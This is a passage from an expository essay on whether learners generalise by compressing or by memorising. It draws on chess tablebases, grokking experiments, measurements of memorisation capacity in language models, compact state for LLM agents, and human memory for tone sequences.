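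The bird photographs would be a harder test. Storing only the labels of the 3,033 one-off species, at about 13 bits each, takes some 40,000 bits. With 10,000 examples, those bits alone add 118 percentage points to the error-tolerant bound used for language models. Forgetting the labels adds only 30 points to the training error, so a learner that minimised the bound would forget them, and its accuracy on new photographs would be 54.5% instead of 69.7%. The bound would still hold, since an upper limit on error can be lower for the learner that does worse. But if networks generalise because they have shorter descriptions, removing one-off cases from a trained network should improve it or at least do no harm. Feldman's argument implies that removing them would make it less accurate, and the benefits of memorisation that Feldman and Zhang measured on image benchmarks support this.

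## Adding memory or constant adjustment instead of compressing

An agent might avoid having to find a short description of a whole large task in two ways. If remembering rare cases makes it more accurate, its memory could be enlarged until the cases fit. It could also hold only a partial solution and keep revising it as the situation changes. Chess is a good test of the first approach, because people have built exact tables for part of the game and know roughly how large the rest is.

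### How far chess tables reach

A chess endgame table records whether the side to move wins, draws or loses with perfect play in every legal position with a given number of pieces, including kings. Programs build these tables by working backwards from every checkmate to the positions that lead to it, and continue until they find no new positions.

*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that there are 423,836,835,667,331 seven-piece positions and that the tables take up 18.4 terabytes. Generating them took five months on two machines, one with 384 threads and more than a terabyte of working memory. The files use about 0.35 bits per position. Recording a win, draw or loss can take up to 1.58 bits without compression, and these files also record how far away the next winning capture or pawn move is. So even this table is heavily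 compressed, although one can still look up the entry for each position.

The number of positions grew by a factor of 146 from five pieces to six, and by 112 from six to seven. Lichess' *Op1* puts the eight-piece total at about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$, 90 times the seven-piece total. At the same 0.35 bits per position, the eight-piece tables would take about 1.7 petabytes, and Lichess doesn't expect them soon.

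A full game starts with 32 pieces. In *On the number of chess positions*, John Tromp reports that he and Peter Österlund randomly sampled a million candidate positions, found that 56,011 were legal, and scaled up to an estimated total of $(4.79 \pm 0.04) \times 10^{44}$. If the tables kept to 0.35 bits per position and the hardware held a terabit per cubic centimetre, the density Shieber assumed for his buildable machine, a table for all of chess would have about 155,000 times the volume of the Earth.

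A partial table can still be useful if some positions come up much more often than others. This is true of chess endings, which are far from random, unlike the lists of numbers that made Levesque's partial table of sums fail. Lichess has a partial table for eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach, because a game starts with eight such pairs and one usually survives. The restriction also makes the table easier to build. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, so every move leads either to another position in the table or to a seven-piece position that is already solved.

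### Storage, time and accuracy

Perfect chess has a short description. A program that tries every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game needs little more than the rules, which fit in a few kilobytes. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the program would have to search about $10^{118}$ lines of play for games of 40 moves a side. Remembering every position it had solved would spare the program most of this work, but it would then need room for the full table. Visiting each legal position once would still take $10^{18}$ times the age of the universe, even at a billion positions per second. So an agent may have room for a short description and still lack the time to use it.

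A neural network can trade some accuracy for speed and a small store. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess without looking ahead. For positions from 10 million human games, they had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. The networks learned to predict which of 128 bands each estimate fell into. To play, a network scores every legal move and chooses the best.

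The largest network had 270 million parameters. If it could store 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues measured for language models, it could hold about 0.06 bits for each estimate it trained on, far less than the 7 bits needed to identify one of 128 bands. It also did well on positions it had never seen. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found the entire sequence of moves.

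The table shows some of the players that Ruoss and colleagues compared. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs themselves, and a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Player | Looks ahead? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
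| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The first two rows show how much extra storage can help, and the two Leela rows show the same for extra computing time. The same Leela network gains 440 points when used to guide a search. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that scale alone might not close the remaining gap of about 400 points between their network and Stockfish, its teacher.

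Its best-known rating, 2895, comes from fast games against humans on Lichess, a different pool of players. Against other programs on the same site, it was rated 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks "grandmaster" level because none has been tested at classical time controls. Engines that search are rated in yet another pool. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but neither can be compared with 2895.

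Miłosz and colleagues started from what they consider the strongest network that plays without search, a 191-million-parameter model from *Chessformer* (2026) that learned by imitating Leela's search. They argue that the moves a search examines most only roughly indicate the best move for a player that can't search, so they had the network play against itself and learn from the results. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play. With fixed storage and no search, getting better at one part of chess can make an agent worse at the rest. Search still helps the *Chessformer* network. The paper reports that Leela, using this network, won several elite tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

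### Why the kind of memory matters

Two agents with the same amount of memory may be able to do different things with it. One example is the task of reading a string of bits and then repeating it backwards. An agent with a fixed set of internal states needs a different state for each possible string, or $2^n$ states for $n$ bits, so it fails beyond some length. An agent with a stack, which is a memory that returns items in the reverse of the order they went in, can put each bit on the stack and then take them all off. Its instructions are the same for strings of any length, though longer strings need a larger stack.

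Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested whether trained networks differ in this way in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require. Tasks at the lowest level need only a fixed number of states, those at the next level need a stack, and those at higher levels need a tape that the machine can read and rewrite. The researchers trained thousands of networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 500. On tasks above the lowest level, ordinary recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size state, mostly failed on the longer inputs. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, failed even on some tasks at the lowest level, including parity. Networks with a stack could reverse long strings, and networks with a tape could copy them.

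Many of the networks that failed had fitted their training data perfectly, so they had enough capacity for the shorter inputs. A stack also gives a network an inductive bias. The same operation works at every depth, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate way to store the 41st symbol.

Later work showed that some of the transformers' failures had other causes. In 2023, several of the same researchers trained transformers with position labels drawn at random from a much longer range, so that high position numbers were no longer new during testing. Average accuracy on the 15 tasks rose by 12 percentage points. That same year, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under standard conjectures, transformers can solve more kinds of problem if they first write out intermediate steps, which act as a memory that grows with the problem.

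### Language-model agents that carry less of their history

A language-model agent typically keeps a record of everything it has done and observed, and rereads the whole record before each action. Nothing is lost, but the record grows with every step and may eventually exceed the amount of text the model can read. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, asked how much of it an agent needs. They replaced the record with a small state $s_t$ that a fixed program $\phi$ updates at each step:

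$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}),$$

where $o_t$ is the latest observation and $a_{t-1}$ the action before it. The agent, based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna, sees only $s_t$ and its instructions.

A language model searched for $\phi$ by proposing programs, combining the better ones and repairing those that failed. A program was acceptable if the agent kept at least 90% of its original success rate and read less text than it did with a simple starting program. Chittepu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of ten families of tasks, six in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and four in a simulated science laboratory (ScienceWorld). The success rates in the table are averages over three runs on new instances, and the reductions in input come from the main run.

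| Task family | Reduction in input | Success with full history | Success with compact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 71% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Look in Light | 17% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Clean & Place | 53% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| Heat & Place | 69% | 77.8% | 85.2% |
| Cool & Place | 70% | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| Two Objects | 7% | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| Lifespan | 48% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| Forces | 5% increase | 63.9% | 69.4% |
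| Classification | 57% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Genetics | 38% | 69.4% | 86.1% |

Across all 254 test instances, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the compact state and 80.2% with its full history, a difference well within the margin of error. When it saw only its most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the compact state, it succeeded 71.9% of the time. So what the agent keeps matters, as well as how much it keeps. In Clean & Place, the state includes a note of which objects are already clean. When Chittepu and colleagues hid that note, the success rate fell from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

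For Two Objects and Forces, the search found nothing better than a list of the last 40 steps. The two success rates for Forces differ only by chance, because episodes there last at most 40 steps and so both versions contain the same information. Both tasks may still have a compact state that the search missed, since it ran for only ten rounds on household tasks and five on science tasks. Finding and placing two objects, for example, should require little more than a record of where each one is.

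The savings were larger on a longer task, in which the agent had to find an object in a grid of nine rooms within 576 steps. The full history grew by about 48 tokens per step and reached 27,500 tokens, while the compact state stayed near 250. The compact state contained the agent's position and heading, worked out from its moves, and the place where it had last seen the target.

The agents in these experiments had room for their full histories, so they didn't have to compress them. The results show how much they could discard. Finding the programs took 5,948 trial episodes for the ten families, and the search compared failed attempts with full-history runs. As with Raz's parity learner, the search for a compact solution used far more information than the solution contains.

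### Whether outside storage avoids compression

An agent could instead store its full history on disk and fetch what it needs. Chittepu and colleagues mention two such systems. MemGPT moves text between external storage and a working context of limited size, and "generative agents" retrieve memories based on how recent and relevant they are.

In some tasks, outside storage lets an agent avoid compression. The one-gigabyte agent can answer every question about the coin-toss function correctly if it has a disk containing the 137-gigabyte table. The 40 input bits are the address of the answer, so the agent doesn't have to judge where to look. Chess programs use endgame tables in the same way, by calculating a position's place in the file. One could say that the agent and its disk together are a larger agent that can store the table.

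This works only if someone has filled the disk and it has an entry for the present situation. If the situation is new, the agent has to decide which old entries are similar enough to help, and a rule for deciding that is a state abstraction. An agent with a million stored memories and room to read ten must also rank them, and a poor ranking can leave it without the one it needs. Fetching the most recent steps is a very simple retrieval rule, and on Pick & Place it did 25.5 percentage points worse than the compact state. Even if the full record was still on disk, it wouldn't have helped an agent that never read the right part.

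For tasks with new situations, outside storage moves much of the compression from the record to the rule for searching it. This helps because an agent that fails to retrieve a detail can try again with a better rule, which it couldn't do if it had discarded the detail. An agent that doesn't yet know which details will matter, like the learners Brown and colleagues studied, therefore has good reason to keep them all.

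### Agents smaller than their world

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the big world hypothesis in 2024. Under this hypothesis, an agent may never have the capacity for the best fixed solution, so it should keep updating an approximate one. Researchers call this tracking.

Suppose a light is either on or off for 100 steps at a time, and a coin toss decides which at the start of each stretch. An agent with one bit of memory predicts the light at each step and then sees whether it was right. The schedule for a billion steps takes ten million bits, so the agent can't store it. If it always predicts "on", it is right half the time. If it predicts whatever it last saw, it is wrong only when the light changes, about once in 200 steps. This works only because the light changes slowly, and it would be no better than guessing if the coin were tossed at every step.

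"Predict whatever you last saw" is also a short rule for updating the agent's memory, and it stays fixed as the memory changes. With tracking, the agent doesn't have to describe the whole schedule, and relies on the compact assumption that the near future resembles the recent past.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the hypothesis by treating the agent as part of its environment. The environment must be able to run any computer program, and each small part of it must change according to the same local rule. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a machine that occupies a finite region of the environment and has inputs, outputs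 and an internal state. However large the agent is, it has finitely many internal states and the environment is unbounded, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce.

They then propose a goal for the agent, called interactivity. Write $b_{\text{past}}$ for the agent's inputs and outputs so far, $b_{\text{future}}$ for those over the next $T$ steps, and $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity. Interactivity is

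$$K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}}),$$

the number of bits that knowing the past saves in describing the future. An agent that always does the same thing scores almost nothing, because its future is simple to begin with. One that acts at random also scores almost nothing, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from what came before.

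Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the highest score an agent can reach lies between a fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, ignoring constants. Their proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates all its behaviour, but the definition also includes its inputs. A tiny agent that receives the same million random bits over and over would eventually score about a million.

That problem doesn't arise in their experiment, where the agent observes only its own previous action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers. Since Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, they use prediction error instead. At each step, the agent plans ten actions. One copy of a simple linear predictor stays frozen while a second copy learns as the actions unfold. The agent's reward is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error, so it does best by acting in ways that are hard to predict at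 first but easy to learn.

Policies built from deep linear networks maintained their scores by producing slowly changing waves. Policies that used rectified linear units, a standard nonlinear component, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. Extra width helped the linear networks a little, and extra depth helped them a lot. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that training through ten planned steps with networks up to four layers deep is like training a 40-layer network, and that the resulting instability may partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed.

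Their second theorem states that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The main objection is that this follows from how the goal is defined. If the predictor stops changing, the frozen and learning copies are identical, so the reward is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with another goal should keep adjusting. For example, an agent that has found the rule for parity can stop learning and still answer every question correctly. For finite machines, the proof also treats "stops learning" as "stops updating its internal state", which would deprive even the one-bit light predictor of its memory.

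Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns ordinary rewards. An experiment without an external environment can't test this.

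## Experiments on learners that run out of capacity

An agent that succeeds on a task too large for its memory can't be using a full lookup table, but it might have found a general rule even with enough memory for the table. To test whether running out of memory makes a learner generalise, researchers first need to measure how much it can store. They can then vary its size or the amount of data it trains on, and check whether it starts to generalise when it can no longer store its examples.

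### Filling language models with random strings

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model memorises by training it on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704. If the trained model gives a string a probability of $2^{-100}$, a code based on the model's predictions takes about 100 bits to represent it, so the model has memorised the other 604. The sum of these savings over the dataset is the total the model has stored.

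They trained GPT-type models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of many sizes, for a million steps each. The models memorised small datasets completely. The largest model in their table of results, with 6.86 million parameters and 16-bit precision, levelled off at 25.1 million bits, which is 3.65 bits per parameter, or enough for about 35,600 complete strings. (One caption gives this model's capacity as 23.9 megabytes. That would be 28 bits per parameter, more than the 16 bits each parameter occupies, so the unit should presumably be millions of bits.) Models at this precision ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

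If a model stores either the whole dataset or as much of it as fits, the bits-per-parameter rate should also predict how much it stores from other kinds of dataset. Morris and colleagues tested this by fixing the number of strings at 4,096 and varying their length or vocabulary. The predictions were off by less than 2% on average. With strings of 4 tokens, a model stored 173,000 of the 180,000 bits. With strings of 256 tokens, it stored 2.44 million of the 11.5 million bits.

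Other experiments have produced different rates. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li taught transformers synthetic facts and found that the rate depended on how often a model saw each fact, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the rate for adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the rest of the model stays fixed.

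| Learner and material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| GPT-type models, random strings, 32-bit precision | 3.83 |
| GPT-type models, random strings, 16-bit precision | 3.51 |
| Transformers, synthetic facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Transformers, synthetic facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Adapter on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, random strings | at least 2.00 |
| Small transformers trained for modular arithmetic, random labels | 0.785 |

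These rates measure what a particular training procedure stored, so they are lower limits on what the parameters could hold. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a model trained on 4 million strings had stored about a fifth less than usual when training ended, and a model trained on 8 million had stored almost half less. They expected both totals to rise with more training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the evidence as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes through the data.

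### When the data are real text

Random strings have no rule to find, so a model that runs out of room for them fails to store the rest. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated 64-token passages of web text to see what happens when a model can generalise. They excluded general knowledge of language by counting only the bits that the trained model saved beyond a reference model, which in the main comparison was a larger model trained on much more text.

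As the dataset grew, the total amount the model memorised rose until the model was full, then fell. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This turning point came at around 100,000 passages, depending on the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest "one theory": a model with no room to memorise passages individually has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation.

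More data would probably improve performance on new text even for a learner with unlimited memory, so the improvement alone doesn't show that limited capacity caused it. The better evidence is that the turning point depended on the model's size and came when the amount of data roughly equalled the model's capacity. The fall in memorisation is also hard to interpret on its own, because a small model trained on a lot of text does worse on each passage than a large reference model. Its measured memorisation would therefore fall whether or not it had learned anything general.

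A second measurement avoids this problem. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every passage they had seen. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so general knowledge of language could account for nearly all their successes.

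Even a model trained past its capacity kept some individual examples. Morris and colleagues looked at which passages this 20-million-parameter model had memorised most. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in languages other than English, mainly Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token. Feldman expects a good learner to memorise rare cases like these.

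The study used its larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, only to test whether one can tell from a model's predictions which passages it trained on. Morris and colleagues predicted how well this test would work from the ratio of capacity to data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they predicted 0.55 or 0.95, the result was within 0.03 of the prediction. When they predicted 0.75, the result was 0.71 for one model and 0.66 for the other. This gives some indirect support for applying the capacity estimates to larger models.

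*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found a similar switch in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Models of three sizes were trained on growing shares of a dataset. Their predictions were very good while they were memorising, got worse as the training set grew, and improved again once they generalised. By then, the models could restore unseen examples about as reliably as training examples.

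### Networks that generalise with room to spare

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Yiding Song and Hanming Ye asked how large a network must be to grok. A natural guess is that it needs only enough capacity to memorise its training data.

Their main task was division modulo a prime $p$. Dividing $a$ by $b$ means finding the number that leaves remainder $a$ when one multiplies it by $b$ and divides by $p$. With $p=7$, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because $5\times 2=10$ leaves remainder 3. For each prime, the network trained on half of all pairs and then had to answer the other half. With $p=113$ there are $113\times112$ pairs, and the network chooses each answer from 115 tokens (the 113 numbers and two symbols). Memorising the training answers without using any arithmetic therefore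 takes

$$\tfrac12\times113\times112\times\log_2 115\approx 43{,}300\ \text{bits}.$$

At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured for their networks, this requires about 55,000 parameters.

They also measured two learning times in epochs, or passes through the training data. The generalisation time is how long a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on division problems it hasn't trained on. The memorisation time is how long a network of the same size takes to fit an equal number of random examples, also to 99%. For most primes, the results fell into three regimes as the networks got larger:

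- The smallest networks had low accuracy on both the training pairs and the new ones throughout training.
- Networks of intermediate size generalised in less time than they would have needed to memorise, and at least some runs showed no delay between success on the training pairs and on the new ones.
- Larger networks fitted their training pairs first and generalised later, which is grokking.

For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that solved the task had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to memorise the training answers. These networks also correctly answered the half of the pairs left out of training. A table of all the answers would have taken twice as many bits as a table of the training answers, so the networks must have learned something more compact than a table.

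But networks could also generalise without delay when they had more than enough capacity to memorise. With $p=107$, memorising takes an estimated 49,000 parameters or so, and a network with 2.8 times as many (137,000) generalised without delay in at least one of ten runs. With $p=197$, Song and Ye tried 18 sizes of network, from 110,000 to 10 million parameters. The largest had more than 50 times the capacity it needed to memorise. Every size generalised without delay in at least one run. Of the 177 runs they could score, 146 had no delay, and the longest delay was six epochs.

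Song and Ye explain these results as a race between memorising and generalising. A network can have enough room to memorise its data but still take a very long time to do it. Across their random datasets, memorisation time depended mainly on the fraction $f$ of the network's capacity that the data would fill, and was roughly

$$12\,e^{11.1f}$$

epochs. A network with ten times the capacity it needs would take about 37 epochs, and one with twice the capacity about 3,100. Even this is probably too low for nearly full networks, because the averages leave out runs that hadn't finished after 5,000 epochs. In a longer experiment, two runs with slightly more than twice the necessary capacity took over 10,000 epochs. Networks with 1.7 and 1.8 times the necessary capacity still hadn't memorised their data after 30,000.

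Generalisation also gets faster as networks grow, but less steeply than memorisation, so beyond a certain size networks usually memorise before they generalise. The size at which the two took equal time predicted where consistent grokking began. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes were in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988), although grokking typically began at about 32% fewer parameters than predicted. The equal-time size also predicted this better than the capacity estimate alone.

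More training data slows memorisation, and in these experiments larger primes also tended to make generalisation faster. Song and Ye extrapolated both trends and predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Grokking returned when they reduced the training data. At $p=197$, it began at about 760,000 parameters when they trained on 40% of the pairs, and at about 110,000 when they trained on 25%.

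The measurements have some weaknesses. Song and Ye count grokking as consistent only if all ten runs show a delay, so "no delay" may mean that only one of the ten runs lacked one. Delays near the boundary are short. With $p=113$, the shortest delays for networks of 138,000 to 155,000 parameters were 2 or 3 epochs, although the fitted laws put the total time to generalise at more than 150 epochs. Memorisation times depend on whether training accuracy is scored with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Song and Ye scored it with dropout, and scoring the same runs without it made memorisation appear 2 to 14 times faster. The generalisation time and the delay come from the same accuracy records, so the correlation between them is not an independent test.

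It is also unclear how widely the result applies. For modular addition and multiplication, the crossing point still ranked the primes in nearly the right order, but it was no better than a prediction from the prime and the type of task. When Song and Ye varied the number of layers, they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 2 of 25 cases.

Diffusion models provide separate evidence that learners can generalise without a shortage of capacity. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained models with 400 to 700 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. With 256 training strings, a model produced valid strings only by copying. With 4,096 or 16,384, its error rate fell below 15% before it began to memorise, even though it had at least 24,000 parameters for each training string. Before memorisation began, two models trained on separate sets of strings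 had learned the same function. The training time before memorisation grew in proportion to the number of training strings. Performance on new strings got worse if training continued after memorisation began.

### Two meanings of grokking

The two capacity studies seem to contradict each other because they use "grokking" for different things. Morris and colleagues compare models trained on different amounts of data, and say that grokking begins when the data fill a model's capacity, so a model groks when it is too small to store its data. Song and Ye follow the usual definition, delayed generalisation during the training of one network, and in this sense a model groks when it is large enough to memorise its data quickly.

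Both sets of results fit the view that a shortage of capacity can prevent a learner from memorising but doesn't itself make it generalise. A shortage isn't necessary, because networks with far more capacity than they needed generalised at once. It isn't sufficient either, because models can run out of capacity on random strings, which contain no pattern to generalise from, and Song and Ye's smallest networks failed on both training pairs and new ones even though a short rule existed.

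Capacity still affects the outcome well before it runs out. A nearly full network memorises very slowly, so a smaller network has more time to generalise before it memorises the data. A shortage of capacity could also help later in training. The large diffusion models generalised and then went on to memorise, which a model without enough room couldn't have done. This may be part of what happens with real text, but Morris and colleagues did not time memorising and generalising separately, so their results can't show whether it is. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) makes a related criticism of theories that explain memorisation by the ratio of capacity to data. These theories usually assume that training fits the data almost perfectly, so they don't explain how the course of training affects generalisation.

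The adapter experiments include a small example of general learning without measurable memorisation. On several models, the adapter stored nothing measurable from the largest sets of random strings. On one of these models, training still reduced the number of bits needed to encode unseen random strings from 1,068 to about 840. The adapter had learned the distribution of random tokens, which all the strings shared, before memorising any individual string. Training was short, so lack of time, as well as lack of capacity, may explain the absence of memorisation.

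None of these experiments closely resembles a large language model learning an open-ended task. Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models with up to about 20 million parameters, and caution that their results may not carry over to other data, architectures or training methods. Song and Ye's tasks have an exact rule that covers every case. Ordinary text has many partial regularities and a long tail of exceptions, so a model can generalise about some of it while memorising the rest.

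### People remembering sequences of tones

Human memory has a small capacity, so people may also compress what doesn't fit. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) tested this with sequences of two tones, A and B. They proposed that people store a sequence as a short program in a mental language, with instructions to stay on the same tone, switch to the other, or repeat a group of instructions. Repetitions can contain other repetitions. The complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest program, which depends on the number of instructions and the number of digits needed to write the repetition counts. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB are equally complex on this measure, although the second sequence is twice as long.

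Planton and colleagues played participants a sequence repeatedly and asked them to respond when one of its tones was wrong. They combined response times and errors into a single score in milliseconds, where higher is worse. For ten sequences of 16 tones, the correlation between complexity and this score was 0.98. On the most complex sequence, participants noticed only 41% of wrong tones. Participants also sometimes heard a third tone that never belonged to any sequence, so they could detect it without remembering the pattern. They noticed 96% of these tones, and complexity had about a tenth as much effect on their scores for them.

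The effect of complexity grew with the length of the sequence. After allowing for how often each tone followed the other, Planton and colleagues found that each extra unit of complexity added 52 milliseconds to the score for sequences of 16 tones, 24 for 12 tones and 11 for 8 tones. For 6 tones it added 1.4, indistinguishable from zero. People can hold roughly four to seven items without compressing them, so this pattern would be expected if they compress mainly when a sequence exceeds that limit. But the effect grew gradually, with no sharp threshold.

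The type of stimulus mattered as well as length. In another experiment, the same participants heard sequences of 8 tones and saw equivalent visual sequences, which they found harder. Each unit of complexity added 54 milliseconds to the score for visual sequences and 22 to the score for tones. General slowness is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the average visual score was only 42% higher, while the effect of complexity was more than twice as large. Planton and colleagues suggest that people compress more when a sequence is harder to store.

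A rival explanation is chunking, in which people group neighbouring items and remember the groups. A simple version treats each run of identical tones as a chunk and measures a sequence's complexity as the sum of $\log_2(1+L)$ over the runs, where $L$ is the length of a run. For 16 tones, this gives 16 bits if A and B alternate and about 6 if eight As precede eight Bs. The two patterns are equally complex in the mental language, and participants' scores supported this. Across the experiments with tones, which had 113 participants, the chunking measure fitted much worse than the mental language.

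A combination of the two ideas fitted best. The least complex program for ABBAAB divides it into AB, BA and AB, which splits the pair of Bs and the pair of As. When Planton and colleagues allowed only programs that kept runs of the same letter together, the complexity of ABBAAB rose from 5 to 9, and the predictions improved across the whole set of sequences. They chose this version after seeing that people found a similar sequence harder than expected, so it needs testing on new data.

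Chunking and compression are difficult to separate. *Developmental Abilities to Form Chunks in Immediate Memory* uses the compressibility of a sequence to measure how easily people can chunk it. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* points out that an earlier study attributed better memory for increasing or decreasing runs of digits to compression, without suggesting how the compression might work. Redintegration means rebuilding a faded memory from existing knowledge. Someone who half-remembers a regular pattern could fill in the rest this way without storing a compressed version. Behaviour alone may not distinguish these possibilities. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence of compression in the brain.

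Planton's task also tests memory for a sequence that participants have already heard many times, so good performance doesn't show that they could generalise. An earlier study by the same group came closer to testing generalisation. Participants saw a dot move between the corners of an octagon and had to complete the sequence by predicting positions they hadn't yet seen. A richer version of the mental language predicted performance in young children and in adults with and without formal schooling.

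## Whether the ability must be built in or can be discovered

A learner can use a general rule only if it can find one. The rule for parity can be written in 19 characters, but no single bit of the input gives any hint of it. Researchers disagree about whether a learner can discover such rules unaided or must be given part of them.

### Regularities that appear only after recoding

In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) distinguish regularities visible in the raw data ("type 1") from those that appear only after the learner re-describes the data ("type 2"). Their earlier report of the same name (1993) gives a small example with two input numbers and an answer of 0 or 1.

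| First number | Second number | Answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first number alone doesn't help predict the answer, which is 1 half the time whatever that number is, and the second helps only a little. Their difference is enough to predict it every time, because the answer is 1 exactly when the numbers differ by 1. But the learner has to think of subtracting them. Any program that could process the data is a possible recoding, so there are infinitely many, and Clark and Thornton conclude that brute-force search can't in general find the right one.

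Parity is Clark and Thornton's purest case. With three bits, knowing one or two of them leaves the answer at exactly 50:50. They trained networks of many shapes on 12 of the 16 possible four-bit inputs. The networks usually fitted those 12 within 1,000 passes, but never did much better than chance on the other four.

A learner can still search an infinite set of programs in order. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a method that divides running time among programs according to their prior probability, for instance $2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits. It finds a solution within a constant multiple of the time that the best program needs, but that constant is $2^L$, or about $6\times10^{45}$ for the 152-bit parity expression. In a language that could state the same rule in 50 bits, the factor would still be about $10^{15}$. The obstacle is therefore the length of the rule in the learner's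 starting language.

Clark and Thornton think any rule about relations between inputs can have the same property as parity. They cite a simulated robot that had to approach small objects and avoid large ones. To tell them apart, it needed the ratio between an object's apparent width and its apparent closeness, and standard learning methods generalised poorly.

Their remedy is to learn in stages, so that each solved problem supplies a new input for the next. Their example is a learner that is given poker hands and can only subtract two numbers and test whether numbers are equal. It can detect a straight by subtracting neighbouring cards in a sorted hand and checking that every difference is 1. It can detect two pairs with two equality tests. Once it has both detectors, it can directly see the regularity that a straight beats two pairs.

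Damper (1997), in *Parity is not a generalisation problem*, rejected the main example, and there is a good case for doing so. Sixteen functions fit the 12 training inputs, one for each way of answering the other four, and the data alone give no reason to prefer parity. A network that picks another function is wrong only if we already assume that parity is the right answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a particular learning method, but it supports the broader point that the preference for parity has to come from something other than the examples.

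Another commentary, *Trading spaces: A promissory note to solve relational mapping problems* (1997), objected that the proposal explained only in outline how people learn such relations so easily, and that the promised general-purpose algorithm did not yet exist. Oberlander (1997) argued in *Of ants and academics* that people often do the recoding outside their heads, by constructing external representations. Writing down the carried digit in a long sum is one example. *Why computation need not be traded only for internal representation* (1997) added that several of Clark and Thornton's own examples, such as cultural artefacts, are external too. Thornton and Clark (1997) replied in *Relational learning re-examined* that existing algorithms were often poorly equipped for such problems, and that the solution was to use representations already achieved to reduce the search.

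### What a learner gains from seeing the steps

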